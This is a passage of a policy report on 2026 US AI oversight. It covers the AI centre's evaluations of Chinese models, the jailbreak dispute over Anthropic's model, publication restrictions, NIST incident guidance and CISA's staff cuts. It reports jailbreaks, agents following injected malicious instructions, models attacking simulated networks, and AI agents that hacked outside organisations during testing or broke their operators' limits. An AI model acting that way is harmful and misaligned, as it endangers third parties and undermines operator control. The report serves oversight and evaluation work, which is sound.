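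The centre had little influence on this decision, although it belongs to the department that issued the order. Transformer reported that the centre seemed to have tested the model days before Anthropic withdrew it, and that Fall had received a briefing on what the model could do. But Politico's list of officials who gave their views does not include Fall or anyone else from the centre. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the order had taken effect. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that the official Amazon contacted with its concerns was Bessent, who had no direct responsibility for testing AI models.

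However, officials could reasonably have wanted a new assessment from the NSA, because the centre probably did its first tests before anyone in government knew about Amazon's technique. The process under EO 14409 did not exist yet, so the episode is better evidence of how officials made decisions in June than of how the August framework works.

The disagreement was about how dangerous the technique was, not whether it worked. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, every other model that Anthropic tried could do the same. If that is right, blocking Fable did little to keep the ability from attackers. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published the NSA's review.

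The centre did contribute to the response. Anthropic trained an additional safety filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often. The company wrote that researchers from the centre had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos for some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. The centre's tests may have helped persuade officials, but Transformer gives more weight to pressure from Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Because the centre had stopped publishing its assessments, outsiders have only Anthropic's description of the centre's findings.

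The dispute also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to measure the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. NIST could help make such a scale more credible, because the companies drafting it would also have jailbreaks of their own models scored on it.

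### Towards the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters based its report on one by the news site The Information, which cited a White House official. The official blamed problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the White House made decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official told the site that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, when Fall replaced Burns.

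On 8 November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report, citing two former government officials, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. By early December it was still unclear whether the three officials had formally changed jobs or only changed whom they answered to. An informal arrangement would leave the centre's budget and legal position at NIST unchanged, but could still affect what its staff choose to test and how they present their findings. In October, Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government, which gave another senior official a say in the centre's field.

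### Coordination and independence

Supporters of the change hope that the centre's findings will reach the people who make decisions. That matters because in June officials relied on the NSA and imposed the controls before Fall held his technical meetings, even though the centre had useful information about Anthropic's safeguards. But the centre already had a link to the White House by then if Kratsios and Cairncross had accepted Lutnick's invitation in April. Cairncross was on the calls with Amodei, yet the centre's tests still seem to have had little influence. A closer reporting line may not help unless officials also agree to consider the centre's results before they act.

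The NSA has an advantage in expertise because its staff carry out cyber operations and can compare a model's abilities with secret knowledge of how foreign governments attack networks. A purely civilian tester could miss dangers that take such knowledge to recognise. But the centre can get the NSA's help without moving to the White House, since the NSA joined the centre's testing taskforce in 2024.

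Some people also expect the move to raise the centre's profile and perhaps its funding. Officials close to the president could defend its budget request more effectively, but the administration asked for a large increase in April, months before the planned move.

The main objection, which critics raised with the Associated Press, is that political officials could suppress or soften findings that embarrass the White House or harm a favoured company. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered the centre's results. Companies already have several routes to influence. The Brennan Center is a legal policy institute that strongly criticises the administration. Its *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, helped persuade Trump to delay EO 14409. Sacks dropped his opposition after the White House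 shortened the review period.

The centre's independence was already limited, and the move would weaken it further. The White House had removed one of its directors, and the centre sits in a department whose main purpose is to promote economic growth. Ministers and presidents do have a legitimate role in deciding whether a dangerous model should go on sale, because that decision involves foreign policy and economic costs as well as test results. The case for independence is stronger for the tests themselves, because an official who wants to allow or block a release should not be able to change the results.

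EO 14409 creates a similar problem at the NSA. If one agency both sets the threshold and decides which models reach it, nobody outside the agency can catch its technical mistakes. A threshold set too low could delay harmless models, while one set too high could let a dangerous model through without review. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, which are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The assessors would check the evaluations, and federal officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. A government programme for approving cloud computing services already divides the work this way.

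These research centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. They are less independent of the government, because they would be checking the work of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, one of their main customers. An extra check would also take up part of a review that lasts at most 30 days. Even so, it would give a second group of experts the chance to find errors without making the classified tests public.

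The federation also wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model can help a company find flaws in its own systems before attackers do, and may bring a commercial advantage. Published criteria would let a rejected company challenge the decision. They would also give NIST a defined role in the process, which now requires only that NIST be consulted.

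Others want Congress to create a stronger civilian authority. The Brennan Center argues that only Congress can set up and fund an independent body to test advanced models and possibly license them. Trahan also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which would create a civilian-led federal framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported her saying that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian body created by Congress would have a firmer legal basis than the US AI centre has now, but it would still need the NSA's help to judge the most serious cyber risks, and some of its findings would have to stay secret.

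## What the US AI centre tests and publishes

In June 2026, officials told the US AI centre to stop publishing its assessments. It has since published reports on three Chinese models and none devoted to an American one. The lack of American assessments predates the order, since the latest full assessment of an American model on NIST's list of the centre's work dates from late 2024. The centre's reports also no longer include findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship, but these were already missing in May, before the order.

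### How an evaluation works

Testing an unreleased American model starts with a voluntary agreement. Slides that NIST showed its outside advisers in March 2026 set out the usual terms. The developer gives the centre access to models before and after release, and waives the terms of service that forbid testers to attack the safeguards. The centre gives the developer its results in confidence so that the company can fix weaknesses. The slides include no commitment to publish, so a public report on an American model was always optional.

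The centre sends unpublished findings to national security agencies through the testing taskforce it leads. It also has research agreements with outside groups, such as RAND, a think tank, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Some of these agreements give the centre access to private tests.

The centre can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes one such test, of a model from a Chinese developer. The testers downloaded the model, ran it on the centre's own cloud servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results. The matching results made it unlikely that a mistake in the set-up had lowered the model's scores.

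The centre tests a model's capabilities and safeguards separately. For capability tests, it uses versions of American models without their outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the models can do. For safeguard tests, it uses the version available to the public. An American model's capability score can therefore overstate what an ordinary user could get it to do.

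Most of the tests are benchmarks. Anyone can check results on a public benchmark, but a model may have seen the questions during training, so the centre also uses private benchmarks. In PortBench, which the centre built, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and the score depends on how many hidden checks the new version passes. The centre also controls how much text each model can process, so that a model can't score higher simply by working longer.

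To combine the scores, the centre uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, then estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The centre converts ability into points, and a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50 per cent chance, a model 400 points ahead has a chance of about 91 per cent. But a single score can hide uneven ability, such as when a model is excellent at mathematics and poor at cyberattacks.

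### What the published evaluations found

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The differences in security were larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The centre also tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as email to carry out tasks. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many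 inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

Lutnick used the results to announce that "American AI dominates", which might make readers wonder whether the centre was testing models or promoting American ones. The centre's next DeepSeek evaluation gives some reason to trust its testers. In 2025 the centre had found that an American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks.

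NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covered nine capability benchmarks. The table shows six of them and the combined score.

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer security puzzles | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
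| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Combined score | All nine benchmarks | 800 | 999 | 1,260 |

GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro means that its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. The centre concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results showed it level with models two months old.

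The choice of tests explains much of this disagreement. The models score close together in science and mathematics, where most are near the maximum, so the gap comes mainly from the first three rows. The centre chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked them because DeepSeek did badly on them. Two of the benchmarks in the first three rows are not public, and a model that had trained on public questions would do worse on them. But they are also harder, which leaves more room for models to differ, so the scores alone don't prove that DeepSeek had trained on public questions. The cyber score is less certain than the others because the centre ran only some of the tasks and estimated the rest.

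The centre's next joint assessment with UK AISI covered Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The two bodies published their findings on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This gave defenders a few days' warning, but neither body could have delayed the release.

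One test, ExploitBench, measured how far the model could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent but never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious result. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent in this comparison, but 21 per cent on the same benchmark in the centre's report on that model six days earlier, so small differences between these scores mean little.

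The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help once someone gave it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended company.

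The centre judged the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. UK AISI separately reached the same conclusion on its short cyber tasks and placed GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier overall.

### The May 2026 agreements

In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements allow related research and testing before and after a model's public release. The department had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the centre's new duties. Five large developers then had announced agreements, while the centre's appropriation was still about $10 million.

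In a letter of 13 August, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, cited reports that the centre had removed public documentation about its testing agreements with technology companies. He asked Lutnick to justify the removal.

NIST's list of news about the centre has no entry for the May announcement, although it still includes agreements with the General Services Administration and OpenMined, a nonprofit. The omission fits the reports but doesn't confirm them, because the list also omits at least one evaluation that is still on NIST's website.

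There is no public sign that any of the five companies has withdrawn from its agreement, and deleting the web page does not cancel the agreements. Anthropic was still working with the centre in June, after the announcement. But the deletion makes it harder for outsiders to find out what access the companies promised, and so to notice if one of them later gives less.

### The order to stop publishing

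Officials never published the June order, and news reports describe it differently. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an instruction to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models, which would perhaps still let the centre report on Chinese models that trail the frontier. Gizmodo called it a pause in reports on model reviews while agencies carried out EO 14409, so the centre should be able to publish again once the new process is running. The White House finished the framework for that process in August, but no full report on an American model had followed by early December.

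An order from officials including Cairncross took away the centre's authority to publish, but the centre could still test models. The order came amid concern that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

The security argument is reasonable for some details. Attackers could exploit a weak safeguard in a widely used model if a report identified it before the developer had fixed it. The argument is weaker for overall scores, which can show that a model is dangerous without helping anyone to misuse it. The centre kept publishing such scores after the order. Its July report on GLM-5.2 includes ExploitBench results for Mythos Preview (57 per cent), GPT-5.5 (41 per cent) and Claude Opus 4.8 (38 per cent), and compares the public safeguards of several American models with those of GLM-5.2. Officials either allowed these comparisons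 as an exception or never meant the order to cover them.

In his letter of 26 June, Budd also asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the reports on DeepSeek help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The centre published its GLM-5.2 report three weeks after the letter. Budd's request may have helped, but the testers had finished the report on 8 July and no public evidence links its publication to the letter.

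Khanna's letter focused on propaganda. The administration's AI Action Plan told the centre to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna cited reporting that the latest evaluations no longer included such results, and asked whether the centre would test future models for propaganda and disinformation. He also asked for the reasons behind the order to stop publishing, and how the department planned to manage the risks of Chinese open-weight models while the centre had no permanent director.

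Jake Taylor, who helped to set up the centre at NIST and now runs an AI company, argued in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that AI capabilities were growing faster than anyone's capacity to check them. Taylor called for public, standardised safety tests. But publishing all the questions would make the tests less useful, because developers could train their models on them. For PortBench, the centre publishes the scores and a description of the task but keeps the questions private, which is a workable compromise.

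### Output before and after June 2026

The table lists the centre's main publications from September 2025, along with DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with the centre. The Associated Press was therefore too broad when it reported on 8 November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", in the summary of a story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

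| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Evaluation of three DeepSeek models | Capability, cost, security, censorship and adoption |
| Late 2025 | Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability of a Moonshot model |
| By 27 March 2026 | Draft NIST AI 800-2, NIST AI 800-3 and 800-4, AI Agent Standards Initiative | Guidance and standards |
| 1 May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability and cost |
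| **Early June 2026** | **Order to stop publishing assessments** | |
| 17 July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Capability, agent security and safeguards |
| 23 July 2026 | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 | Cyber capability and safeguards |
| Between mid-August and mid-October 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Another Z.ai model |
| October 2026 | Incident practices, with the NSA and CISA | Guidance |
| 28 October 2026 | DualChem | Benchmark for chemistry risks |
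| 24 November 2026 | Draft SP 2400-801 | Guidance on measuring uplift |

The centre published three evaluations of Chinese models in about eight months before the order, including the one in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, and three in the four months after it. The centre could therefore still test and publish quickly after losing two directors. The increase doesn't prove that it became more productive, because the pace depends partly on when Chinese companies release models. The centre published four evaluations in 2026, the same as the number of reports on frontier models that NIST forecast for 2027 if Congress provides no extra money.

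For American models, the clearest change came much earlier. The latest full assessment of an American model on NIST's list is a joint test with the British institute from late 2024, before Trump took office. Between then and June 2026 the centre mostly published American results as points of comparison in its reports on Chinese models, and it has continued to do so. The order may have stopped reports in preparation, especially after the May agreements gave the centre access to more models, but outsiders cannot tell how many, if any, because nobody had announced them.

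The order also can't be the reason the propaganda results first went missing, because the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation came out about five weeks earlier and covers only capability and cost. The 21-page GLM-5.2 report has sections on cyberattacks, agents and safeguards, but none on censorship. The centre may have stopped testing for propaganda, or it may be keeping the results within government. If it still runs the tests, officials still have the information Khanna wanted, but the public no longer does.

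In November the administration also refused to release key documents about the model testing framework under EO 14409, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It did so despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project that followed a freedom of information lawsuit.

### Standards and guidance

The order concerned model assessments, and the centre has continued to issue voluntary guidance. Some of the documents offer much more practical help than others.

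NIST AI 800-3 helps evaluators decide how far to trust a score. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on government business, the document separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions that the set represents. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives the same answers every time, its accuracy on those questions is exactly 80 per cent. But if the questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, its accuracy on the whole pool could plausibly be from about 72 to 88 per cent. An evaluator who overlooked this might conclude that a rival scoring 83 per cent was better when the difference was only luck. The document recommends statistical models that can estimate this uncertainty more precisely if evaluators set them up correctly.

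NIST AI 800-4 covers monitoring AI systems after release. The centre based it on workshops with practitioners and a review of published research. It describes current methods and unsolved problems but doesn't give detailed instructions. A company could use it to find gaps in its own monitoring.

The AI Agent Standards Initiative is a programme to make agents secure and able to work with one another's systems, so that people can adopt them with confidence. The centre also ran a public consultation on agent security, which drew about 400 responses. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, summarised the responses and found repeated requests for shared resources. Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents, and Lockheed Martin and others asked for a public database of AI vulnerabilities. Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that existing federal definitions of a security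 incident don't fit cases where an agent causes harm while using access its owner gave it.

Guidance published in October partly addressed that last concern. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one where an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that break its operator's limits or controls. The definition excludes cases where an attacker directed the agent, which ordinary cybersecurity guidance already covers.

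Over the summer, as Taylor noted, systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked outside organisations during testing, which made the need for such guidance clear. The document lists ten voluntary practices for developers, including monitoring agents, preserving evidence and confirming that containment works before restarting an agent. It also recommends that developers notify the government, which could give officials information they now lack, though companies are not required to do so.

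NIST's cybersecurity staff are working on the same problem. More than 400 people attended their workshop in May, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of the agency's main incident response guide among the next steps. Until they finish it, many organisations will use a guide written mainly for attacks by people.

The centre's newest draft, SP 2400-801, concerns uplift, the extra help a model gives someone beyond what they could do without it. Researchers often measure uplift by comparing how two similar groups do a task when only one can use the model. This matters for weapons risks because a model that repeats textbook facts may add little, while one that corrects a beginner's mistakes could add a lot. Shared methods would make it easier to compare different laboratories' findings. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*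 (2026), people can comment until 22 February 2027, so a final version is still some way off.

DualChem is a benchmark for the same risk. Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers and governments, built it under a research agreement with the centre, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. The benchmark's 600 questions have both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models usually answered a question even when they identified it as having a possible dangerous use.

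The benchmark gives government testers questions that models have not seen in training, and it covers a danger that the classified process under EO 14409 leaves out. It does not measure uplift directly, because a correct answer does not show that a beginner could do the work. The results also come from a company that hopes to build similar tests for the government in other fields.

The centre's guidance has appeared more slowly since the spring. By 27 March it had released the three NIST AI documents in the table and announced the agent initiative, but NIST lists no further guidance from it until October. The gap began before the June order and overlapped with the changes of director, which may have delayed approvals. The centre also had 400 responses to read. In March it was planning guidelines on agent security and on preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers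 of a rival's model. Neither was on the list by late November, though NIST had set no public deadline for them.

Other parts of NIST kept publishing during the gap. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method that the agency released in August for organisations that want to design their own AI tests. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* announces another draft, on protecting the data centres where companies train and run models, with comments due by 25 September. The slower pace was therefore limited to the centre, whose small staff has to write guidance as well as test models.

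## CISA's loss of a third of its staff

CISA lost about 1,000 employees, close to a third of its workforce, between January and early June 2025, before Congress had voted on the administration's request for a cut of that size. In the agency's next budget, Congress cut funding by only about 9 per cent. CISA began to rebuild in 2026, and by September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances. The agency has had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025.

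### Counting the loss

News reports usually put CISA's workforce at 3,300 or 3,400 before the cuts and at 2,300 or 2,400 afterwards. *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (Geller, 2025) quotes an employee who said the agency was "down to around 2,200". CISA lost between 27 and 35 per cent of its staff, depending on which figures are right, so "about a third" is a fair description.

Budget papers contain higher numbers because they also count empty posts. According to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025), the request for fiscal 2026 would have cut CISA from 3,732 funded positions to 2,649. Defense One (2025) reported that the same request would reduce the workforce from 3,292 employees to 2,324. Defense One's figures are almost certainly full-time equivalents, because AFCEA, an association for defence and security technology professionals,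 gave figures for the following year's request that imply a nearly identical starting point of 3,294 full-time equivalents.

| Measure | Before the cuts | 2026 request | 2027 request | Actual level after the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded positions | 3,732 | 2,649 | 2,865 | |
| Full-time equivalents | About 3,292 | 2,324 | 2,528 | |
| Headcount | 3,300 to 3,400 | | | 2,200 to 2,400 |

The cut requested for 2026 was therefore about 29 per cent on either measure. Subtracting today's headcount from the 3,732 positions would overstate the loss by 300 to 400 people, because that many posts were already vacant. The 2,324 in the request is also easy to mistake for the number of people who stayed, because the two figures happen to be close.

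### How people left

The largest known group left through the Workforce Transition Program, in which the Department of Homeland Security offered staff deferred resignation, early retirement or a payment for leaving. Geller reported that more than 600 CISA employees left in that round, and two people familiar with the departures put the number closer to 700. Another 300 to 400 had therefore left by June 2025 in other ways, including dismissals, an earlier round of offers and ordinary resignations. The published figures don't show how many left in each of these other ways.

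More people accepted the offers than the department had planned for. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the 2026 budget request projected the programme would remove 325 positions, about half the number of people who left. The department said it would refill only "mission-critical" posts. But managers have limited control over who accepts a voluntary offer, and experienced security staff can often earn more in private companies. Many of those who left were senior or mid-level career officials.

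Some departures described as voluntary may have been reluctant. Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (January 2026) quotes a former senior official who said most former colleagues had left and "I don't know anyone who wanted to leave". Axios also cited reports that the department had moved some CISA staff to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and other immigration offices at the end of 2025. No total for these moves is public. Staff on temporary loan still count towards CISA's headcount, unlike those who transfer permanently, so CISA may have had fewer people doing its work than the headcount suggests.

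Contractors are missing from all these figures. Many stopped working for CISA when the government abruptly cancelled their contracts.

### What Congress enacted

The administration asked to cut CISA's budget by about $495 million for fiscal 2026. Congress cut it by $268 million from the 2025 level, to $2.6 billion, according to *Homeland Security*, a summary of the bill by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The bill included $20 million to hire people for critical posts, which would cover about 100 people for a year if each cost $200,000 in pay and benefits.

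The money came late because the bill did not become law until 30 April 2026, seven months into the fiscal year and at the end of a funding lapse that had begun in February. The final version left out ICE and CBP, whose arrest tactics were the subject of the dispute, according to fedbudgetguy's *Homeland Security Appropriations*. That change probably did not affect CISA's share.

Most of the 1,000 employees had been gone for about a year by then. They left during fiscal 2025, when CISA's budget was still about $2.87 billion, so a lack of appropriated money cannot explain why they left. Some members of Congress tried to prevent further losses. Briefly's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain 'sufficient' staffing levels* quotes language for the 2026 bill telling CISA to keep enough staff "to effectively carry out its statutory missions".

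The fiscal 2027 request, published on 3 April 2026, is harder to interpret because officials and reporters measured the cut differently. A White House summary put it at $707 million, but SC Media's *CISA to get significant budget cuts under Trump's fiscal 2027 budget* cites another budget document that put it at $361 million. AFCEA calculated a net cut of just over $385 million after transfers and other adjustments. SC Media suggests the documents used different starting points because the department had no 2026 appropriation when officials wrote the request. The $707 million may also leave out money CISA would gain from transfers.

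The administration requested $2.49 billion for CISA for 2027, about $110 million, or roughly 4 per cent, less than the $2.6 billion Congress enacted for 2026. The cut to CISA's existing work could be larger, because part of the $2.49 billion would pay for duties from the department's former office for countering weapons of mass destruction.

A proposed cut to CISA's budget has already been discussed in the Senate as if it had been enacted. At a hearing on 19 November 2026, Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, asked about the removal of 1,000 people and $385 million from the agency (Gooding, 2026, *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears*). The people had gone, but the $385 million matches the net cut in the 2027 budget request. For 2026, Congress enacted a cut of $268 million.

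The House Appropriations Committee approved its own 2027 bill by 34 votes to 27 on 11 June (*Committee Approves FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Act*, 2026). The committee's Democrats said in *Republican 2027 Homeland Security Funding Bill Falls Short* (2026) that the bill would cut CISA by more than $250 million. If they were comparing the bill with the 2026 appropriation, CISA would get about $2.35 billion, less than the president requested. If they were comparing it with 2025, CISA would get about $2.6 billion, the same as now. CISA was still operating on temporary funding in early December.

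### Empty posts in the 2027 request

The 2027 request would remove 867 positions and 766 full-time equivalents. It starts from 3,732 positions, the same number as before the departures of 2025. It would leave 2,865 positions and fund 2,528 full-time equivalents, which is more than the number of people CISA had after those departures. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, from May 2026, nevertheless described the request as cutting another quarter of the staff.

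Most of the posts the administration wants to abolish are therefore probably empty. Abolishing them would make the loss of staff harder to reverse but would not require CISA to dismiss another 867 people. Some teams could still lose staff, because the request would also close or shrink particular programmes.

### Which programmes closed

CISA's cuts are clearest in election security. In 2025 the agency stopped funding external election security programmes and halted much of its help for state and local election officials. Congress restored funding for an election information-sharing centre in the 2026 budget, but the administration proposed ending the whole programme in 2027. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, the 2027 budget request would also close the chemical safety programme and reduce other support for companies and local officials.

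| Work | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Help for election officials | CISA halted much of it and ended outside funding | Done in 2025 |
| Remaining election security work | Close | Proposed for 2027 |
| Chemical plant safety | Close | Proposed for 2027 |
| Bombing prevention and school safety | Close | Proposed for 2027 |
| Stakeholder engagement | Remove 120 of 145 positions and over $50 million | Proposed for 2027 |
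| Regional security advisers | Reduce their number | Proposed for 2027 |
| Training for infrastructure operators | Reduce support | Proposed for 2027 |

Closing the chemical programme would do less harm than cutting the stakeholder engagement division, because the programme lost much of its force in July 2023, when Congress let the law behind its inspections of high-risk plants expire. The stakeholder engagement division runs CISA's partnerships with companies and other governments. According to MeriTalk, the request would close the offices that manage the division's councils, where government and industry discuss threats, and those that handle outside contacts on international affairs. CISA relies on partnerships like these to persuade companies to act on its advice.

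### Nearly two years without a confirmed director

Jen Easterly, the last director confirmed by the Senate, left in January 2025 at the end of Biden's presidency. Trump nominated Sean Plankey to replace her, but the Senate did not take up the nomination that year. Trump renominated him in January 2026, and Plankey withdrew in April.

Madhu Gottumukkala, CISA's acting director for part of this period, lost the post in February 2026 after a series of scandals. Axios reported that Gottumukkala had failed a polygraph test and tried to remove the agency's chief information officer. Nick Andersen, another CISA official, took over as acting director. In June, the head of infrastructure security moved to the White House cyber office, and several officials changed jobs as a result (DiMolfetta (2026), in *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*).

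In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of Palantir, a company that sells data analysis software to governments. At the hearing on 19 November, LoSapio declined to say who had won the 2020 presidential election and denied that the Capitol came under attack on 6 January 2021. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* that Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to place holds on the nomination. A hold signals that a senator will object to a quick vote. It can't block a nominee permanently, but the nomination will lapse on 3 January 2027 if the Senate has not voted by then. Trump would then have to resubmit it to a Senate with a Democratic majority.

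The vacancy seems to have hurt CISA's influence over policy more than its daily operations, which an acting director can run. People in the industry described Andersen to Axios as experienced. But one industry source said in May that CISA was "at the table, not in the game" as the White House planned its response to Anthropic's Mythos model. CISA did not get early access to Mythos when some other agencies did, and it had not replaced its chief AI officer, its most senior specialist in the field, who left in 2025. In June, EO 14409 made CISA one of three agencies in charge of building the classified benchmark for such models.

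### The case for a smaller agency

The administration argues that CISA had drifted from its purpose. The White House wrote in its 2027 budget that it would return the agency "to its original mission of securing cyberspace and protecting critical infrastructure". Officials have also presented the cuts as a way to end waste and stop the government from policing speech.

The complaint about speech concerns CISA's practice, before the 2020 election, of passing reports of false posts about voting to social media companies. Critics called this censorship. CISA had stopped the practice before the 2022 elections. According to a source who spoke to Axios, Trump also resents the agency because its first director, Chris Krebs, called the 2020 election secure. The president's critics see the cuts as revenge, but a person could think a cybersecurity agency should stay out of disputes about online posts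 without sharing Trump's view of that election.

There is also a reasonable argument about efficiency, since some experts doubted that CISA was very effective at protecting critical infrastructure even before the cuts. LoSapio told senators, "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security," and argued that spending on the right tools could reduce risk. In January 2026 Gottumukkala told Congress that CISA was going "back on mission". According to Axios, he said the agency had helped more than 4,000 victims in 2025 and that its operations centre had assessed over 30,000 incidents. These figures show that the agency kept working, but without matching figures for 2024 it is unclear whether it did more or less than before.

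No public count breaks down the departures by division, but CISA's later recruitment gives a good idea of where the gaps were. In *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026), Andersen listed the teams that most needed recruits: the operations, cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications divisions, and regional field staff. Most of these do the work that the White House calls CISA's original mission. The administration's case would be stronger if the losses had fallen mainly on elections and other work it considers outside that mission.

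The transfers to immigration offices also fit poorly with the stated aim of returning CISA to cybersecurity. Most of the departures fit it poorly too, because they came through an offer open to staff across the agency, which could not remove only the work that officials thought wasteful. The proposed programme closures fit the aim better, although partnerships with infrastructure companies are arguably part of CISA's original mission too.

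### The hiring drive

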